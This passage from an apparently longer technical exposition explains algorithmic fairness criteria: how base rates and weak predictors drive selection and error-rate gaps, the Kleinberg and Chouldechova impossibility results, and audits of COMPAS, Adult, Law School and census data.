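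A predictor can be "weak" in this sense without being unusually poor. Under this model, d = 1 gives an AUC of 0.76, a little better than the 0.72 of McNamara's reoffending model. Even at d = 2, where the AUC is 0.92, the groups' true-positive rates differ by 22 points and their false-positive rates by 11.

### Why weak evidence makes the base rate matter more

To admit someone from B, the programme needs evidence strong enough to outweigh odds of four to one against. With d = 4, a score of 0.35 is enough. Capable applicants score 2 on average, so nearly all of them clear the cut-off. With d = 1, equally strong evidence requires a score of 1.39, but capable applicants average only 0.5. Most capable applicants from B therefore score below the cut-off, and the programme refuses them because of how other members of their group tend to do.

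If the test were useless, the programme could rely only on the base rate. It would then refuse everyone in B and be right 80% of the time. The weak test raises accuracy in B only slightly, to 81.4%.

The same calculation appears in research on perception. Gao, Tortell and McClelland (2011), in *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, studied choices in which one correct answer earns more than the other. This difference in reward shifts the best cut-off just as unequal base rates do. The best shift is inversely proportional to d, and with no signal, one should always pick the better-paid answer. When people had to respond at different delays after a stimulus appeared, their bias towards the better-paid answer was largest at the shortest delays, though still smaller than it should have been, and shrank as they had longer to take in the evidence.

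In this model, the base-rate term of the selection gap can badly understate the effect of the base rates. It accounts for 28 of the 30 points with the strong signal but just 5 of the 44 with the weak signal, even though the groups differ only in their base rates.

The cut-off also depends on the relative harm of the two kinds of error. If a false positive is six times as bad as a false negative, the probability threshold is 6/7 and the weak test's cut-offs rise to 1.79 in A and 3.18 in B. The programme then admits about 5% of A and fewer than one in 1,000 people from B. The gap between the selection rates falls from 44 percentage points to 5, but their ratio rises from about 8 to about 65.

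### Leaving the group out

Now suppose the programme is not allowed to use group membership and sees only x. If the groups are the same size, 35% of all applicants would complete, and the best single cut-off is ln(0.65/0.35)/d, or about 0.62/d.

| | d = 4 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off, both groups | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| True-positive rate, both groups | 96.7% | 45.3% |
| False-positive rate, both groups | 1.6% | 13.2% |
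| Selection rate, A | 49.2% | 29.2% |
| Selection rate, B | 20.6% | 19.6% |
| Selection gap | 28.6 points | 9.6 points |

The error-rate gaps are exactly zero in both cases. Among people who would complete, x has the same distribution in A as in B, so any single cut-off admits the same share of them from each group. The same is true of people who would drop out. Unequal group sizes would change the cut-off without creating an error-rate gap. By McNamara's theorem, the selection gap equals the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates.

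With the strong signal, leaving out group membership makes little difference, raising the overall error rate from 2.0% to 2.2%. With the weak signal, leaving it out raises the overall error rate from 24.7% to 27.7%, and the admission rate for capable applicants falls from 69% to 45% in A and rises from 19% to 45% in B.

The group-blind score is also miscalibrated within each group. Among applicants with a blind score of exactly 0.5, 65% of those in A would complete, compared with 32% of those in B. These figures are the same for every d, although a strong test gives few people a score near 0.5. A cut-off at a blind score of 0.5 therefore selects people in A only if their true probability of completing is above 65%, and people in B only if it is above 32%.

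In the diabetes data, Asian patients have diabetes more often than White patients of the same age and body mass index, so a model that leaves out race underestimates the risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for White patients. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, a 1.5% screening threshold on the race-blind score corresponds to an actual risk of about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients.

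### Data in which blindness changes nothing

The zero gaps depend on the features having the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, which is the condition Zhao and colleagues studied. A laboratory test that reacts to a disease the same way in everyone would plausibly meet this condition, even if the disease is more common in one group.

In other data, the outcome depends on the features in the same way in both groups. The original two-level entrance test was like this, so the optimal group-aware and group-blind rules are the same. With such data, the score is calibrated within each group, but error rates generally differ between the groups, and removing the group from the inputs does not narrow the gap.

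The bell-curve test would produce data of this kind if the testing company reported each applicant's group-aware probability of completing instead of x. A programme that saw only this number, and never the applicant's group, would admit the same people as the group-aware rule. With d = 1, its true-positive rates for the two groups would be 50 points apart.

The 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* points out that if group membership adds no predictive value, a developer could in theory train an accurate model on one group alone, such as white men, and apply it to everybody. Few developers would feel safe doing so, because the relation between features and outcome often differs between groups, as it does in the diabetes data.

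### Low total error limits the gaps

The bell curves are only a model, but part of the result holds for any predictor, however it was built. In each group,

error = p × FNR + (1 − p) × FPR,

where FNR is the false-negative rate. Neither term can be negative, so neither can exceed the total. It follows that

FNR ≤ error/p and FPR ≤ error/(1 − p).

If the programme makes the wrong decision for 1% of the applicants in each group, the false-negative rate is at most 2% in A and 5% in B, and the false-positive rate is at most 2% in A and 1.25% in B. The false-negative rates therefore differ by at most 5 percentage points, and the false-positive rates by at most 2.

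Low error also keeps a group's selection rate close to its base rate. Wrong admissions raise the selection rate above the base rate and wrong refusals lower it, so the two can't differ by more than the group's total error rate. If the base rates differ by 30 points and each group has 1% error, the selection gap must be between 28 and 32 points. High accuracy in both groups therefore produces both nearly equal error rates and a selection gap close to the base-rate gap.

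For the weak test, the bounds are almost useless. Its 18.6% error rate in group B is compatible with a false-negative rate of up to 93%, and the actual rate is 81%.

What counts as low error depends on the base rate. If only 1% of a group has the outcome, a predictor that selects nobody has an error of 1% and a false-negative rate of 100%. The error must also be low in each group. If B made up 5% of all applicants, the overall error could be 1% even with an error of 20% in B, which is enough to refuse every capable person in it.

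### People far from the threshold

A small change in the threshold affects only people at the margin, whose scores are close to it. But an error rate averages over everyone with a given outcome, including people whom any sensible threshold would treat the same way. Economists call such averages infra-marginal. They depend on the whole risk distribution, which is how a group's true probabilities are spread between 0 and 1. Every rate in the confusion matrix can be calculated from that distribution and a threshold.

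The problem first drew attention in research on police searches, where a common check compares how often searches of different groups find something. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, imagine white drivers who have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers who have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, regardless of race, so their searches succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% for black drivers. The lower success rate wrongly suggests that officers require less evidence to search black drivers.

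The same researchers construct a harder case, in which officers search 71% of one group and 64% of another, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches, respectively. These rates could arise if officers search the first group at a threshold of 30% and the second at 35%. They could equally arise from thresholds of 30% and 25%, if the second group's risks are more spread out. The same rates could therefore reflect discrimination against either group.

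Error rates have the same weakness. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives the example of prosecutors who begin enforcing low-level drug laws, mostly against Black people. The people they arrest have a low risk of violent reoffending, so judges release them before trial. Suppose that judges had been detaining 200 of the 600 Black defendants who would not have reoffended, a false-positive rate of 33%. Then prosecutors add 400 low-risk defendants, who are all released and do not reoffend. The rate falls to 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. An auditor who looked only at the false-positive rate would record an improvement, even though judges still detain the same 200 people and 400 more people have been arrested.

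The false-positive rate can also fall because predictions get worse. In group B of the bell-curve example, it is 4.5% at d = 2, 3.0% at d = 1 and about 0.1% at d = 0.5. The rate is lowest at d = 0.5 because the weakest test admits almost nobody, including fewer than 1% of capable applicants.

The 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* proves that, for almost every set of smoothly spread risk distributions, the optimal rule, a single threshold on the true probability, violates both demographic parity and equality of false-positive rates. "Almost every" is a technical term here, meaning that equality requires a coincidence that any small change to the distributions would destroy. The theorem concerns exact equality, so it is compatible with the 1.3-point gap in false-positive rates under the strong signal.

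The error rates are still accurate, and with the weak test the programme does refuse 81% of capable applicants from B. But an auditor can't tell from that figure alone whether the programme set B a higher standard, used poor information or faced a different mix of applicants. People seem to care about such explanations. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 participants to judge a hypothetical medical system and found that their views depended partly on what they believed had caused the disparities.

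Some papers use "infra-marginality" differently. In *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019) define it as the share of people for whom a classifier's decision differs from that of a single threshold on the true probability. By that measure, the group-aware rule scores zero, although its error rates differ. The group-blind rule, which has equal error rates, scores about 17% under the weak signal and about 1% under the strong one. Biswas and colleagues also prove that this share differs from the classification error by no more than a fixed amount that depends only on the data.

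### Which group has the higher error rates

In the bell-curve example, the group with the higher base rate has more false positives and fewer false negatives. A simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows the same pattern for a calibrated score and 20,000 people split equally between two groups, with base rates of 50% and 30%. The pattern holds at every shared threshold.

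Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, proves it under two conditions. First, at each score, the outcome must be equally common in both groups, and it must become more common as scores rise. This is weaker than calibration as defined above, since a score of 7 out of 10 need not mean a 70% probability. Second, the score distributions must have a monotone likelihood ratio, which means that the share of A with a given score, divided by the share of B with that score, never falls as scores rise. For the original entrance test, this ratio is 0.5 at the low score (40% of A against 80% of B) and 3 at the high score (60% against 20%), so the test meets the second condition.

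When both conditions hold, the group with the higher base rate has a higher selection rate, a higher false-positive rate and a lower false-negative rate at every threshold that separates people at all. Its positive predictive value is at least as high as the other group's. Camp also proves a minimum size for the disparities. If A has the higher base rate, at least one of these must be true:

FNR_B / FNR_A ≥ p_A / p_B, or FPR_A / FPR_B ≥ (1 − p_B) / (1 − p_A).

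The reason depends on which group has the larger share of its members exactly at the threshold. If A's share is at least as large as B's, the same is true at every higher score, because the ratio never falls. False positives therefore make up at least as large a share of A as of B. The false-positive rate divides this share by the share of the group without the outcome, which is smaller in A, so the inequality for false-positive rates follows. If B has the larger share at the threshold, the same argument applied to lower scores gives the inequality for false-negative rates.

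With base rates of 50% for A and 20% for B, either B's false-negative rate is at least 2.5 times A's, or A's false-positive rate is at least 1.6 times B's. Under the weak signal, both are true, with ratios of 2.6 and 10.4. Under the strong signal, only the second is true, with ratios of 2.2 and 2.4.

The theorem concerns ratios of error rates, so it allows the differences between those rates to be very small. According to Camp, several popular fairness toolkits report these ratios, and some give 80% to 125% as the acceptable range for a fair model. The strong test would fail this check badly, although its error rates differ between the groups by less than 3 percentage points. Any calibrated model for these two groups would also fail, however accurate, if it made some errors and its scores had a monotone likelihood ratio.

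The guarantee is much weaker for rare outcomes. With base rates of 2% and 1%, a false-positive ratio of 1.01 would satisfy it.

An auditor can check the second condition directly because it involves only the model's scores. Camp cites work by Gaebler and Goel, who found that it holds for models of reoffending, loan repayment, police searches and law school admissions. It can fail when one group is easier to predict than the other. It fails for the imaginary drivers because the white drivers' risks are 1% and 75% while the black drivers' are 1% and 50%, so the ratio of white to black drivers drops to zero at 50% and becomes infinite at 75%. With risk distributions like these, an auditor can't tell from the base rates alone which group will have the higher error rates.

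## Which fairness criteria can hold together

Camp's theorem assumes a particular ordering of the score distributions, whereas the best-known theorems on fairness criteria assume only that the groups' base rates differ. When base rates differ, no two of demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration within groups can both hold unless the predictor is always right or carries no information.

### The three pairs

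When base rates differ, demographic parity and equalized odds can hold together only if decisions are unrelated to the outcome. By McNamara's formula, the selection gap under equalized odds is (TPR − FPR) times the base-rate gap. Demographic parity requires this gap to be zero, so TPR must equal FPR. Likewise, a score that meets both criteria at every threshold has the same distribution among applicants with positive outcomes as among those with negative outcomes, so it can't help predict the outcome.

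Parity conflicts with equalized odds only because equalized odds requires both true positive rates and false positive rates to match across groups. Equal opportunity requires only the true positive rates to match, so it can hold together with parity. Suppose the programme admits 80% of the people in each group who would complete, along with 5% of those who would drop out in A and about 33% in B. It then satisfies equal opportunity and admits about 42.5% of each group. Auditors often use parity because they can check it without a record of outcomes, but they need that record to tell whether parity conflicts with equalized odds. Bargh and colleagues therefore recommend examining base rates before relying on parity.

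*Demographic parity and calibration.* A calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate, which is 0.5 in A and 0.2 in B. Demographic parity requires the score to have the same distribution, and so the same average, in both groups. No score, including a perfect or useless one, can therefore satisfy both criteria.

Parity is easier to combine with equal positive predictive value, which concerns only the people selected. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, show that both can hold if the ratio of the groups' true-positive rates is the inverse of the ratio of their base rates. For example, the programme could admit everyone in B who passes the original entrance test and a random third of those in A who pass. It would then admit 200 people from each group, and 160 of each 200 would complete the programme. But those 160 are 80% of the capable applicants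 in B and only 32% of those in A. If negative predictive values must also be equal, the criteria conflict again, because a group's selection rate and its two predictive values together determine its base rate.

*Calibration and equalized odds.* The proof comes from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Let x be the average score among people who would drop out and y the average among people who would complete, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. Calibration makes each group's overall average equal its base rate, so

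(1 − p)x + py = p.

For A, this simplifies to x + y = 1, and for B, to 4x + y = 1. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 3x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1. Everyone who would drop out scores 0 and everyone who would complete scores 1, which is perfect prediction. The same steps work for any two unequal base rates.

The proof requires only that the two groups have the same average score among people who would complete and the same average score among people who would drop out. Kleinberg and colleagues call these conditions balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class. Equalized odds at every threshold would imply both. A calibrated score can satisfy one without the other. For example, if R² is 0.2 in A and 0.5 in B, the average score among people who would complete is 0.6 in both groups, but the average among people who would drop out is 0.4 in A and 0.1 in B.

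The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement and rules that randomize. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease with more carriers among women than among men. Any imperfect test for carriers must then give skewed probabilities for at least one sex, give non-carriers of one sex higher average scores than non-carriers of the other, or give carriers of one sex higher average scores than carriers of the other.

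If the groups have equal base rates, all the criteria can hold together, since giving everyone the base rate as a score meets them. The most accurate score may still fail to meet them, because the features may predict the outcome better in one group. Achieving balance then reduces accuracy.

When base rates differ, the group-aware Bayes-optimal score is exactly calibrated, misses parity by the full base-rate gap, and approaches balance only as R² approaches 1. Calibration alone is a weak criterion, since a score that gives everyone their group's base rate, such as 0.5 in A and 0.2 in B, is also calibrated.

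### Chouldechova's identity

A similar conflict affects yes-or-no decisions. In any group, false positives make up (1 − p) × FPR of the members and true positives make up p × (1 − FNR). The ratio of false to true positives is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives the identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to analyse COMPAS:

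FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups. The false-positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 in A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 in B. The rate is four times as high in A because the odds p/(1 − p) are 1 in A and 0.25 in B.

The programme can choose which of the three rates will differ. The table keeps B's rates fixed and changes A's.

| Rates made equal | PPV, A and B | FNR, A and B | FPR, A and B |
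|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 5% |
| PPV and FPR | 80%, 80% | 80%, 20% | 5%, 5% |
| FNR and FPR | 94%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 5%, 5% |

The programme can equalize PPV and FPR only by turning away 80% of the capable applicants in A, which few people would call an improvement for anyone.

Chouldechova studied 6,150 Black and white defendants in Broward County, whose reoffending rates were 51% and 39% respectively. The odds of reoffending were therefore about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. If COMPAS had equal positive predictive values and equal false-negative rates for the two groups, its false-positive rate would also have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

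As Matsui Smola and Smola point out, a decision rule can also have equal PPV, FNR and FPR across groups without perfect prediction if it makes no false positives. If the programme admits half of the capable applicants in each group and nobody else, PPV is 100%, FNR is 50% and FPR is 0% in both. The negative predictive values still differ, at 67% in A and 89% in B.

### Calibrated scores with equal-error decisions

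The theorems apply two criteria to the same output. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) applies calibration to the score and equalized odds to the decision based on it, and shows that both can then hold exactly.

The better test from earlier, with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% in both groups, shows how calibration and equal error rates can hold together. Each person's score is the completion rate among people in their group with the same test result. In A, people who pass score 0.95 and people who fail score 0.05. In B, they score 0.83 and 0.01. These scores are calibrated, and a threshold of 0.5 admits exactly the people who pass, so the error rates are equal. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues still holds, since the average score of people who would complete is 0.91 in A and 0.79 in B. This difference doesn't affect the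 error rates, which depend only on whether each score is above the threshold.

Reich and Vijaykumar prove that this works for a given decision rule whenever the completion rate in each group is at least the threshold among people admitted and below it among people refused. Here, any threshold from just above 0.05 to 0.83 would meet that condition. A programme that treats false positives as six times as bad as false negatives, and so uses a threshold of 0.86, would refuse everyone in B. More informative features widen the range of workable rules.

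On the COMPAS scores from Broward County, with a threshold of 0.54, their method removed the racial gaps in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. They also used a national survey to predict who would be able to pay rent, mortgage and utility bills, as a stand-in for loan repayment. The most accurate score would have approved 79.5% of creditworthy people with more education and 66.1% of those with less. The adjusted score would have approved 72.7% of creditworthy people in both groups, with an average squared error of 0.073, only slightly above the most accurate score's 0.072.

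The method starts from the best available score and withholds some of its information, merging or randomly shifting some people's scores until the threshold gives the desired error rates. A lender who could see the original score would have a reason to use it instead. Predictive values also remain unequal, so approved applicants in different groups still have different chances of repaying.

### How much room approximate agreement leaves

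Exact equality is a demanding standard that nobody expects from real data. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate theorem, in which calibration and the two balance conditions hold to within a proportion ε. Then either the base rates are within f(ε) of each other, or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

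With a tolerance of 1%, f is about 0.105. The base rates in the running example differ by 30 points, which is more than f, so people who would complete must have an average score of at least 0.895. With a tolerance of 10%, f is 0.54, which is larger than the difference in base rates, so the theorem places no restriction on these groups.

Because the tolerance is proportional, the theorem treats averages of 0.05 and 0.02 among dropouts as far apart. Matsui Smola and Smola prove a version in differences. For a calibrated score, whose averages for the two outcomes are R² apart within each group, their identity implies that

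R² ≥ 1 − (largest gap in average score among people with the same outcome) / (base-rate gap)

in each group. With the running base rates, keeping both gaps within 3 points requires an R² of at least 0.9, and keeping them within 15 points requires at least 0.5. With Chouldechova's base rates for Broward County, a 5-point tolerance would require an R² of about 0.58. McNamara's model of reoffending in the same county had an R² of only 0.11 to 0.14, so approximate agreement was well out of reach there.

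The criteria are easier to reconcile for decisions. A test with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% in both groups would have positive predictive values of 99% in A and 96% in B. If the false-positive rate were 5% in both groups, these values would be 95% and 83%.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, divided FPR, FNR and PPV into steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations that satisfy Chouldechova's identity in two groups. The count was 3,640 when the groups' rates had to match exactly and 199,314 when they could differ by up to 10 points. With a 5-point tolerance, they found solutions for base-rate gaps of up to 10 points, and in some cases up to 20. Solutions were most common when both base rates were near 50%, and more common when PPV was high. All the counted combinations are arithmetically possible, but some belong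 to poor predictors.

The next tests used real records: Ukrainian and Portuguese exam results, Taiwanese loans, Bangladeshi diabetes patients and American census data. For each of 32 combinations of an outcome and a grouping, an optimization program searched for a set of people to select such that FPR, FNR and PPV nearly matched across groups and at least 30% of the selections were mistakes. It found one for 29 of the 32 combinations.

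The size of the base-rate gap did not determine which cases failed. For the German exam, the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students, an 18-point gap, and no selection worked. For a commuting-time outcome, the largest gap between racial groups was 21 points, but selections of 5% to 55% of people worked. Chouldechova's identity suggests why, because it depends on the odds, which differ nearly fourfold for the German exam and about 2.4-fold for commuting.

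The optimization program selected people using everyone's actual outcomes, which a real predictor doesn't have. Bell and colleagues therefore showed that suitable selections exist, but not that a model could learn to make them. They list finding such models as an open problem.

### Why a finite checklist is not enough

An organisation cannot certify that an algorithm is fair by adopting a longer list of approximate checks. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list is enough, even if every check on it comes out exactly equal across groups. They call this the Pokémon theorem because no such list catches every criterion.

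In the simplest version, a criterion compares the two groups' averages of some function of the features, such as the share of people whose score exceeds 0.5. Two groups can satisfy m such criteria and still differ in a way that a further criterion would detect. To see why, suppose the groups start out identical and the possible feature values are divided into m + 2 cells. Changing the second group's share in each cell while keeping all m averages the same and the total at 100% means satisfying m + 1 linear equations in m + 2 unknowns, so some nonzero change is always possible. This holds even when base rates are equal.

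The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends on a definition of fairness that treats groups as fully equal only if their data have the same distribution. Someone who defines fairness as equal true-positive rates needs to check only those rates. The argument also requires data with many possible values, because d − 1 well-chosen criteria are enough if the features take only d values. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a remaining difference matters depends on the application.

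The leftover difference shrank at different rates on three datasets: Adult (men and women), COMPAS (Black and white defendants) and 2018 census data on income in California (white and non-white respondents). The measure was the square of a standard statistical distance between the groups' feature distributions. Reducing it to 10% of its original value took 12 of the best possible general-purpose criteria on Adult, 2 on COMPAS and 30 on the California data. Separately, after the groups were matched on the average of every input feature, a statistical test still detected a difference between them in all three datasets.

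### How much signal a fairness budget allows

Matsui Smola and Smola also quantify the conflict between parity and equalized odds when neither holds exactly. They measure a decision's predictive signal in a group by |TPR − FPR|, which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for useless ones, and prove that

signal ≤ (selection gap + largest error-rate gap) / base-rate gap.

The proof rearranges the selection-gap decomposition so that the base-rate gap times the signal equals the selection gap minus a weighted average of the two error-rate gaps. That average can't exceed the larger of the two in absolute value. If the programme allows a selection gap of 10 points and error-rate gaps of 5 points, its signal can be at most (10 + 5)/30 = 0.5. For the better test, the bound is 27/30 = 0.9, which equals its signal. For the original entrance test, the bound is 59/30, which has no effect because the signal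 can't exceed 1.

Any rule with equal error rates lies exactly on the bound, but that does not make it a sensible policy. For example, the programme could reduce the selection gap by applying the better test to a random half of the applicants and refusing the rest. This would halve both the selection gap, to 13.5 points, and the signal, to 0.45. The rule would still lie on the bound, even though it discards information about half the applicants.

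In the experiments, the base-rate gaps were 19.9 points on Adult, 13.2 on COMPAS and 8.6 on the California data. Matsui Smola and Smola trained three kinds of model designed to strip group information from the features, with various weights on fairness. Every resulting classifier satisfied the bound, but they note that this "follows by algebra" and is not evidence for the theorem. More usefully, most classifiers were well below the bound, so they had larger gaps than their signal required.

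They then used an optimization program to choose randomized thresholds for each group, aiming for the strongest signal with exactly equal error rates. On held-out data, the gaps were 1.09 to 1.17 times the minimum for that signal on Adult and 1.005 to 1.10 times on the California data, depending on how the results were averaged over ten random splits. On COMPAS they were 1.87 to 2.60 times the minimum, but the sample was too small to show whether the rule failed to reach the minimum.

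On all 30 combinations of dataset and split, the strongest signal with equal error rates matched the best that a threshold could achieve in the harder-to-predict group. On Adult, that was 0.63, compared with 0.73 in the easier group. Equalizing error rates therefore reduced the signal only in the easier group. The selection gap that remains under exactly equal error rates is the signal multiplied by the base-rate gap, which is about 12.6 percentage points on Adult, 4.0 on COMPAS and 5.5 on the California data.

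## Gaps measured in real data

Rudoler and colleagues applied their method for measuring gaps in the true probability, rather than in one fitted model, to two datasets common in fairness research. The first is a reconstruction of Adult with 49,531 people. The outcome is an income above $50,000, and the groups are men and women. The second, Law School, covers 20,798 American law students. The outcome is passing the bar exam, and the groups are white and non-white students. Both predictions are group-blind, meaning that sex is not an input for Adult and race is not an input for Law School.

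### Estimating the gaps of the true probability

The method, called targeted learning, starts by fitting two models to 60% of the records. One predicts a person's outcome from their features, and the other predicts their group. On the remaining 40%, the researchers average the predicted outcome in each group and then correct the averages. To correct the men's average, they subtract each person's predicted probability from their actual outcome, weight the difference by the chance that someone with those features is a man, and add the result. If the outcome model had underestimated the chance of a high income for the kinds of people who are mostly men, these differences would be positive on balance and raise the men's average.

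In simulations with 10,000 training records, the resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap about 95% of the time when at least one of the two models had the right form, but only 72% of the time when neither did.

The table gives the estimated gaps in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Adult, men minus women | Law School, white minus non-white |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, everyone | 18.0 (17.0 to 19.1) | 19.2 (17.2 to 21.2) |
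| Average score, people with the outcome | 7.2 (3.9 to 10.5) | 13.5 (12.0 to 15.0) |
| Selection rate at a threshold of 1/2 | 17.6 (16.6 to 18.6) | 22.8 (20.4 to 25.2) |
| True-positive rate at a threshold of 1/2 | 12.2 (8.2 to 16.2) | 12.2 (10.0 to 14.4) |

On Adult, the gap in average scores falls from 18 points among everyone to 7 among people who earn more than $50,000. On Law School, looking only at students who passed the bar removes less than a third of the gap. If the scores explained the same share of variance in both groups, the (1 − R²) formula would give an R² of about 0.6 for income and 0.3 for bar passage. The income figure is very rough because the 7-point estimate has a wide interval and the uncorrected model gives 10 points.

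Applying a threshold makes the income result less favourable. The selection gap hardly changes, but the gap among high earners grows from 7 points to 12, which is about two-thirds of the selection gap. For bar passage, the threshold widens the selection gap and slightly narrows the gap among students who passed.

The thresholded estimates are also less reliable. They include no correction, so they equal what an ordinary audit of the fitted model would find. Their intervals apply to the true probability only if the model is accurate enough and few people have scores close to 1/2, and Rudoler and colleagues did not verify these conditions. They also didn't report false-positive rates, so their results cover only one of the two rates that equalized odds compares.

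On a scale where zero means that group membership adds nothing to a prediction that already uses the features, the estimates were 0.0008 for Adult and 0.0001 for Law School. The Adult figure is likely low in part because the features include a person's role in the household, such as husband or wife. With values this low, group-aware and group-blind scores are nearly the same, and each group's average score should be close to its base rate. On Adult, the 18-point gap in average scores is near the 19.9-point base-rate gap that Matsui Smola and Smola recorded.

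### COMPAS

COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The figures at the centre of the 2016 dispute come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. ProPublica obtained the scores of 11,757 people assessed before trial in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to later criminal records. Its two-year analysis covers 7,214 of these people. A score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, counts as a positive prediction, and the outcome is a new arrest within two years. The rates below are calculated from the published counts, with differences taken before rounding.

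| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% | 12.1 points |
| Rated medium or high risk | 58.8% | 34.8% | 24.0 points |
| False-positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 21.4 points |
| False-negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | −19.7 points |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% | 3.8 points |
| Correct predictions | 63.8% | 67.0% | −3.2 points |

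Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS gave a higher-risk rating to 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, it gave a low-risk rating to 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the score made very different mistakes for the two groups. According to Camp, Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the score was fair because it had equal positive predictive values. In these data, the predictive values were within 4 points of each other.

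COMPAS was a weak predictor. Its predictions were correct for 65% of all the defendants, while predicting no new arrest for anyone would have been correct for 55%. Its ten-point scale ranked pairs of defendants correctly 66% of the time, and Northpointe's own study reported 68%.

In the selection-gap identity, the base-rate term accounts for only 3.5 points of the 24-point gap for COMPAS, and unequal error rates account for the rest. But the error rates may differ because the base rates do, and we can check this roughly with the bell-curve model. A distance of d = 0.75 between the curves fits the COMPAS error rates fairly well in both groups. With that d, the recorded base rates and a probability threshold of 1/2, the optimal group-aware rule has a selection gap of 26 points, a true-positive gap of 25 and a false-positive gap of 21, compared with 24, 20 and 21 for COMPAS. A predictor that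 made the best use of equally weak information would therefore have had gaps about as large. COMPAS may still have had other faults, and arrests are an imperfect record of who reoffends.

Camp reaches a similar conclusion without assuming bell curves. At each COMPAS score, Black and white defendants reoffended at roughly similar rates. The share of Black defendants with a given score, relative to the share of white defendants with that score, rose with the score. The conditions of Camp's theorem therefore approximately hold. About equal shares of the two groups scored exactly 5, so by the theorem, at that cut-off the white false-negative rate should be at least 1.3 times the Black rate, and the Black false-positive rate at least 1.2 times the white rate. The actual ratios were 1.7 and 1.9.

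But the recorded reoffending rates are too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had correctly left out people with no new arrest whom they could not follow for two years. However, they had kept 998 people who were scored just as late because those people had a new arrest. Removing them lowers the overall two-year rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false-positive rate doesn't change, because it depends only on people without a new arrest. Barenstein found little change in the false-negative rate or overall accuracy, but the predictive values do change. McNamara's model of reoffending used the same 7,214 records, so its base rates are inflated too.

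### Census data

Researchers have used Adult in hundreds of fairness papers, but its income cut-off is unusual. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, found that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of American incomes in 1994, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A standard model predicts correctly for 92.7% of the women in Adult, but predicting an income below the cut-off for every woman would be correct about 89% of the time. When Ding and colleagues moved the cut-off between $6,000 and $70,000, the gaps in selection rates and true-positive rates changed substantially, so a gap measured on Adult depends heavily on that choice.

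Ding and colleagues also built newer prediction tasks from the American Community Survey (ACS), a large annual government survey. On the national data for 2018, the better of their two models predicted whether someone earned over $50,000 with 79.7% accuracy, compared with 63.1% for giving everyone the same answer. For whether a young adult had moved house in the past year, the figures were 75.7% and 73.6%. On the most predictable of the five tasks, the better model still misclassified about one person in five.

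For the California version of the income task, *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports selection rates of 43.3% for white people and 34.1% for non-white people, while about 44% and 36% had high incomes. The groups look almost identical when errors are counted as shares of everyone in a group, as they are in the paper, with each kind of error affecting roughly 10% to 12% of each group. The task looks less close to fair when errors are divided by the number of people with the relevant outcome, which gives false-negative rates of about 26% for white people and 32% for non-white people, and false-positive rates of about 19% and 16%.

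The same researchers warn that gaps measured on one model may partly be due to chance in training. They fitted 101 models to different resamples of the COMPAS data and found that, for nearly a quarter of defendants, the models split almost evenly between the two predictions. They argue that predictions on most standard benchmarks are close to fair once one allows for this arbitrariness, even before anyone tries to make the models fairer.

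Merging groups can also hide large gaps. Zhang and Chu (2026) trained a logistic regression on the California income task in *Same Model, Different People* and compared every sufficiently large racial group separately. The highest and lowest selection rates differed by 37.1 points, four times the white/non-white gap above, and the larger of the two error-rate gaps was 35.8 points. Between men and women, the selection gap was 13.8 points and the larger error-rate gap was 8.8. The model was fairly informative, with an AUC of 0.90.

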